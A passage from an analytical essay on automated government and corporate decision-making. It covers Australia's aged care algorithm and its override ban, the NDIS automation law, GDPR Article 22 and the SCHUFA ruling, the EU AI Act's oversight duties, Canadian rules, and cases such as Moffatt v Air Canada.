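Greg Pugh, another department official, told the hearing that the old system gave assessors too much discretion. People with similar clinical needs got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, level four packages, then the highest level, made up about 20–25% of approved home care packages, but up to 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more funding than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds.

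A gap between 25% and 60% is large enough to justify concern, but it doesn't prove that assessors treated similar people differently, because some places may have older or sicker applicants. The department could have tested this directly by asking several assessors to judge the same cases. Unspent money is also ambiguous evidence, since people may not spend it when no local provider can supply the care.

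Standard rules also cannot remove differences in how assessors record answers. Pugh said that about 24% of assessments took place by phone, and an assessor who cannot see someone struggle out of a chair may record that they manage well. The algorithm would then apply the same formula to a wrong answer.

The research on hiring and bail partly supports the department, because managers and judges who overrode an algorithm did worse on average. But researchers could show this only because they measured results, such as how long new workers stayed. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, no studies have measured how well these integrated assessments predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. Without such evidence, consistency is a weak defence, because an algorithm could underestimate the needs of everyone with dementia and still be consistent.

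Before the tool took over, the department collected data in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, reviewed the data mainly for their suitability for building a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without determining the funding. It advised operating the system for a period without direct funding consequences, and said that whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside the scope of its review. Setting funding without an override was therefore a larger role than the one Taylor Fry had considered. Xia and colleagues describe the same role mismatch for confidence scores.

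This may explain a dispute over whether anyone tested the algorithm. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, it emerged in the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. The department cites the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. But the trial tested the questions, and the Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

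### What 989 requests for review can show

By early June 2026, people had made 989 requests for review since the ban began, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, according to Liao. That is nearly six times as many in about seven months, so the monthly rate was roughly ten times higher. The department had finalised 606 of them:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
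| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not specified | 65 | 11% |

Of the decisions that the department either affirmed or changed on review, it changed 59%. This is a poor estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong, because people who think their result is right rarely ask for a review. At the previous year's pace, assessors would have completed about 117,000 assessments in seven months, and the 132 changed decisions would be only 0.1% of those. That figure is just as poor an estimate, because many older people with a wrong result may not know that they can challenge it, or may be too ill to try.

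The reviews also do not separate the algorithm's faults from other problems. The department may change a decision because an assessor entered a wrong answer or because the person's health has since declined, neither of which would mean that the formula was faulty. Reviewers might also affirm a decision despite a fault in the formula. If they have to apply the same Rules, they would have to affirm a classification that follows correctly from accurate answers, even when it gives the person too little care.

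Even the rise in requests has several possible explanations. The algorithm may have made more mistakes than assessors did, but a new programme and heavy press coverage could also have led more people to complain. Assessors could settle some disagreements on the spot under the old system, so fewer would have reached formal review.

To estimate the error rate, the department would need a random sample of all assessments, including those nobody challenged. Independent clinicians could judge each person's needs without seeing the algorithm's result, and the department could then compare their judgments with that result. Several clinicians should assess each person, because clinicians also disagree.

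The ban removed another source of evidence, because an override with a reason attached records where an experienced assessor thinks the formula fails. At the Senate hearing, department officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's outcome.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

The government made exceptions without restoring the override. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. This is a new rule for one known gap, and Kaplow's theory would recommend such a rule for a situation that comes up often enough. The pathway doesn't help people with rarer diseases that progress just as fast.

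Before 29 June, finalised assessments could not be edited. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that from that date delegates could return an assessment, the assessor could correct the answers, and the algorithm would run again. The delegate sees both the original result and the new one. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "workaround" that spares the department from admitting a problem.

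Editing the answers is the right remedy if the assessor ticked the wrong box, but not if the answers are accurate and the formula still gives the wrong result. Suppose the algorithm puts a man at level 4 and the delegate believes he needs level 5. The assessor could overstate how much help he needs with bathing, and the algorithm might then produce level 5. He would get the right care, but his record would be false, and anyone who later used it to improve the formula would wrongly conclude that the formula had worked. An override would have kept the accurate answers and recorded the disagreement. There is no evidence so far that assessors alter answers in this way, but the new process lets them do so and gives them a reason to.

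The government has also added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the funding does not seem to match the person's needs. According to Liao, assessors can again change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the pathway sensible and asked for more detail, including how people could appeal.

### The Ombudsman's report

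The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported critics' objection that the investigation covered complaints about the assessment system but not the algorithm. The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The finding of unreasonable administration is therefore about how the department ran the system.

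The Ombudsman found that public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results, and that the department had not complied with the Royal Commission's two recommendations. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are reasonable, because anyone who had the equations could read them, but the Rules set out only the first two layers, so outsiders could not calculate a result. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce assessment results.

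The main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower escalation process.

Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, has compared the tool to Robodebt. In both cases, software produced results without a person first judging whether they were right, and the people affected could not easily see how it had reached them. But Robodebt relied on averaging that could not legally prove the debts it claimed, while the Aged Care Rules expressly prescribe the criteria for each classification. A lawful algorithm can still give someone too little care, and its result is harder to challenge because the person cannot simply show that the calculation broke the law.

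### Attempts to restore the override

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on health and aged care, introduced a bill in 2026 to let qualified assessors change the algorithm's result when they judge on clinical grounds that it is wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they think the algorithm's result was wrong. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter calling for human oversight to return.

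The ban was still in place in late November, when a Senate committee published an interim report. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. The committee found that flawed scoring caused severe delays and pushed people into hospital or residential care too early. If so, wrong refusals do serious harm, and it would be a mistake to allow only cautious departures from the algorithm. The finding does not show how many admissions a different score would have prevented.

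The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets classifications and priorities, and the report should reach Parliament in the first half of 2027. Neither measure gives assessors a general power to override the tool.

Yesil points out that an override would not repair the scoring, and would help only the people whose assessors noticed a mistake and acted on it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an immigration case in which staff had the power to correct an automated decision and did not use it. A man identified as Mr D had won an appeal against the refusal of a protection visa, and one division of a tribunal sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs to reconsider. A second division then said that it had no jurisdiction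 because the first had already dealt with the case. Staff entered "no jurisdiction" in the department's records without the reason. In October 2023 the system treated this entry as meaning that he had never made a valid appeal, and automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work in the meantime.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, which showed the mistake. Staff told him to apply for a new visa, then rejected two applications, the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. They also told him that decisions could not be reviewed. His employer had suspended him, and his family went without income for more than two months before a third application succeeded. The Ombudsman found the cancellation unlawful and said staff should have revoked it after checking the information they held. The department agreed to apologise and to review its safeguards.

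Mr D's case and the aged care tool therefore need different remedies. Home Affairs staff needed a duty to check when someone produced evidence of a mistake. Aged care assessors may examine a person for three hours and conclude that the tool's result is wrong, but they lack the power to replace it.

### If the algorithm were a learned model

A delegate's position would be no better if a language model set the classification and the law barred departures from it. The delegate could still check only the answers, and people would still need an outside review to change the result. These problems come from how the government divided authority, so they could arise with any kind of software.

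The department's argument for the ban would be weaker if a language model replaced the formula. A fixed formula gives two people with the same answers the same classification, but a language model may not, and the ban would stop assessors from correcting any inconsistency.

A language model could read the free-text notes, which would address one of the strongest complaints about the current tool. But funding might then depend on how well an assessor writes, since Sauter and Schirmer found that the way a case is described can shift a model's judgement. The criteria would also be harder to publish. Experts can in principle recalculate a classification from published rules and equations, but they could not work out from a written policy exactly how a language model would apply it.

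We cannot tell from the Australian case whether assessors' overrides would have improved the decisions, because the department introduced the ban everywhere at once and left no comparison group. The department could find out by having delegates record the classification they would have chosen, without it taking effect, and asking independent clinicians to judge a random sample of the disagreements. If the clinicians usually sided with the delegates, the ban would be doing harm, but if they usually sided with the algorithm, the department would have the evidence it now lacks for its policy.

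## Whom does the law treat as the decision-maker?

Australia's aged care delegates are the legal decision-makers because they sign, even though they cannot change the algorithm's result. Under European data protection law, by contrast, producing a score can count as the decision even when somebody else makes the formal choice afterwards.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

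The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

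The EU Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

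Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

This is close to Aghion and Tirole's idea of real authority. Bank staff may have had the formal right to ignore a low score, but the Court gave weight to what banks normally did. A high rate of agreement between scores and lending decisions does not by itself prove that banks relied on the scores. The Court did not have to distinguish agreement from reliance because the German court had already assumed in its question that lenders relied strongly on the score, but someone may have to prove reliance in a future case.

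The Court has since strengthened the right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data affected the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her rights.

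### When a model's output triggers a fixed rule

Suppose a benefits agency buys fraud scores from an outside company, and a rule suspends payments to anyone who scores above 0.8. The rule follows the score every time, so the score has even more influence than it had with the German banks. On the Court's reasoning, the company makes a decision when it produces the score. Article 22 still applies to the agency even though its own staff chose the 0.8 threshold, because applying a fixed rule is automated processing too. If the agency calculates the score itself, it is responsible for the whole automated decision.

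A model that only reads documents is a harder case. Imagine an online lender that automatically refuses anyone earning less than €1,500 a month, and a model that misreads a payslip for €1,580 as €1,380. The lender's refusal falls under Article 22 whoever supplies the reading. If another company supplies it, though, it is less clear that this company has also made a decision. Its reading determined the outcome, but SCHUFA's score predicted a person's behaviour, and the court did not extend its reasoning to plain transcription.

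Most of the invoice process falls outside Article 22 because the GDPR protects people, not companies. The exception is a supplier who trades under her own name. If the process wrongly holds her $6,000 invoice and she cannot pay her rent, she could argue that an automated decision has significantly affected her.

### What the UK has changed and the EU may change

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let that person comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

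The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A British lender may refuse loans automatically without first showing that a contract requires it, but it cannot avoid the safeguards just by having an employee click "confirm".

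In the EU, Article 22 still applies in its original form. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. The new text would let a company rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

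### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires each system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

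None of this applies yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* explains that human oversight is among the delayed duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

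The invoice model would probably not count as high-risk. Software that only executes rules written by people is not AI under the Act. Article 14 will therefore cover a learned model that scores benefit claimants but not a hand-written formula that does the same job, even though staff may find the formula just as hard to override.

### Canada's final human decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers software that assists an official's judgement as well as software that replaces it. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. The effects range from brief and reversible at level I to permanent and irreversible at level IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

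This is easier to apply than a test of meaningful involvement, because a department knows in advance which cases need a person. But it is also easier to satisfy in form only. In the immigration case *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the applicant objected to the use of Chinook, a tool that gathers and displays information from applications so that officers can process them faster. The Federal Court said that a visa officer, not software, had made the decision. That fairly describes who held formal authority, but it does not show how much the display shaped what the officer noticed.

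### How a correctly applied rule can be unlawful

When a law gives a public official discretion, the official has to be willing to use it. An official who commits in advance to a rigid rule "fetters" that discretion. A court may then set the decision aside, even if the official applied the rule perfectly, because Parliament asked for a judgement.

The classic English case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). The government could give grants towards industrial equipment, and it had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the rule, but only because officials were still willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Software that rejected every item under £25 and gave the company no way to reach an official would not have met that condition.

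The objection does not apply where the law itself fixes the answer, which is one reason the aged care ban is hard to challenge in court. It also does not normally apply to a private firm, where a finance director may enforce a $10,000 limit without exception.

A human approver does not automatically solve the problem. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) quotes the New South Wales Ombudsman's warning that a system is unlawful if it stops an official from exercising genuine discretion in practice. An official who always accepts a learned model's recommendation could breach this principle as easily as one who always follows a fixed rule.

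Australian government lawyers now have to consider whom the law treats as the decision-maker before they draft a bill. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (OPC, 2026), last updated in March, warns agencies that Senate committees will check whether software might apply fixed criteria to decisions that officials should make on their merits. Agencies must also identify, by position or title, the person with ultimate responsibility for each automated decision.

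An earlier Australian case shows why a named person matters. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a template, and software produced a letter stating that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle Mr Pintarich's debt. He paid it, and the tax office then said he still owed interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process, and that the letter was not binding because the official had never decided to waive the interest.

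### Australia lets software make judgements about disability support

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities and costs more than A$50 billion a year. A 2026 law allows software to make some of the scheme's decisions, including "evaluative determinations", in which an official would otherwise exercise discretion, make a judgement or form a state of mind.

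The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the chief executive of the agency running the scheme must first publish a decision tree. The tree lists circumstances, any one of which always leads to a yes, and others that always lead to a no. Any other case goes to a person. The circumstances must be objective enough for software to detect, and the tree must reflect how the chief executive would decide. For example, software could approve a low-cost piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan.

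The law treats each automated decision as the chief executive's own, which avoids the gap that *Pintarich* exposed. The government argues that the law restricts software to straightforward cases and keeps a person accountable. The chief executive can replace a wrong decision and backdate the correction. People must be told that software made the decision, and they keep the same review rights as if an official had made it.

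Brennan and colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney say that, as far as they know, the power to automate discretion is unprecedented in Australian law. They accept that software suits factual checks, such as whether someone is on a list of citizens, but argue that disability often does not fit categories chosen in advance. Suppose the tree refuses a second wheelchair within five years, and a man loses his first in a house fire. His case matches the refusal branch, so it never reaches a person unless someone has added an exception for fires. Sending unlisted cases to an official does not help people whose case is listed but unusual in some other way.

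Brennan and colleagues also object that only the chief executive can replace an automated decision, a restriction the government presents as the highest level of oversight. They expect a bottleneck, because ordinary staff who spot an error cannot use this power to correct it, and the chief executive does not have to consider their requests. The chief executive has formal authority over every automated decision but will know almost nothing about most of them.

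Writing for UTS (2026), Santow and Sacher argued that the bill removed the usual internal review by a more senior officer. Under the existing law, people who were involved in a decision cannot review it, and the bill made every automated decision the chief executive's. In response, the revised memorandum states that the chief executive may still review these decisions and that other review rights are unchanged. This answers the narrow legal point but does not help people who never ask for a review.

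A separate plan for NDIS budgets raises the same issue as the SCHUFA case. According to Brennan and colleagues, the health department proposed treating the assessment of a person's needs as "an input into the decision" to approve a plan. Under this proposal, a tribunal could order a new assessment but could not change the budget directly. SCHUFA similarly argued that it only supplied information to the lenders. The European ruling does not bind Australia, but its reasoning fits the NDIS proposal. If the assessment largely determines the budget, a review of the later approval does not reach the main decision.

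Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS (2026). The automation provisions were due to start seven days later. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) had proposed prohibiting automated decisions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the last round of Senate changes, none of which dealt with automation. An independent review, due to begin in October 2027, must consider how the law has affected review and appeal rights.

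### Kate Chaney's bill

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended such a framework in 2023 and argues that governments should check what their software does without waiting for complaints. Her bill would require human oversight and a power to override in high-risk cases, and a right to fast review.

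*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary on the parliament-tracking site OPAX, says Chaney's bill would generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. The NDIS law instead permits such automation if the chief executive can reduce the judgement to objective conditions. Chaney's bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them.

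OPAX records no progress on the bill after the day it was introduced, and a private member's bill has little chance without government support. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government has instead asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework. The government accepts the need for fair, accurate and transparent decisions, but Brennan and colleagues point out that it consulted on a framework in late 2024 and had published no outcome by May 2026. By 2024, federal laws already contained 46 provisions that allowed computers to make decisions, often with few safeguards.

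### Companies answer for what their software tells customers

For a company dealing with customers, the law is often simpler. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

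In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known to trust one page of the site over another.

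The tribunal handles small claims and its rulings do not bind other courts, but two weeks later the regional court in Kiel, Germany, took a similar view. It held a business information service liable after the service's software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The service had chosen to publish automatically, so the absence of human involvement was no defence. In the invoice process, an agent that emails a supplier to promise early payment could likewise create a problem for the firm, even if nobody authorised the promise.

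The software's supplier may also be liable. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software, as he described it, took part in the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically. In 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

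### Is it enough that a person could say no?

Suppose a benefits officer has to approve or reject 300 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her 90 seconds for each. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, she can read at most 45 of them and must decide the other 255 without doing so. She has the formal right to reject any recommendation, but whether that satisfies the law depends on which law applies.

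| Legal test | Would her approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not for files she did not read |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Probably not for the same files |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The software might comply, but the agency probably would not, because it has not given her enough support |
| Canada's Directive, levels III and IV | Arguably yes, since a human makes the final decision |
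| Rule against fettering discretion | No, if she never genuinely considers departing from the recommendation |
| Australia's NDIS law | It requires no approval in cases the decision tree covers |

European regulators have rejected token approval since 2018. Their guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown their involvement was more than symbolic.

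These standards are hard to meet because a manager has less reason to check the software as it gets better, as Aghion and Tirole's theory implies. If a court examined each decision separately, it could find that the software alone had made the ones she did not check. The organisation would then find it harder to show meaningful human involvement as the model improved, unless it paid for more checking than its own interests justify.

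An organisation also has to prove what its reviewers did, and testing them with planted errors would give better evidence than a log of approvals. Under the SCHUFA ruling, even careful review by a lender's employee may not be enough if the score comes from an outside credit agency. If the employee relies strongly on the score, the agency has already made a decision under Article 22 before her review begins.
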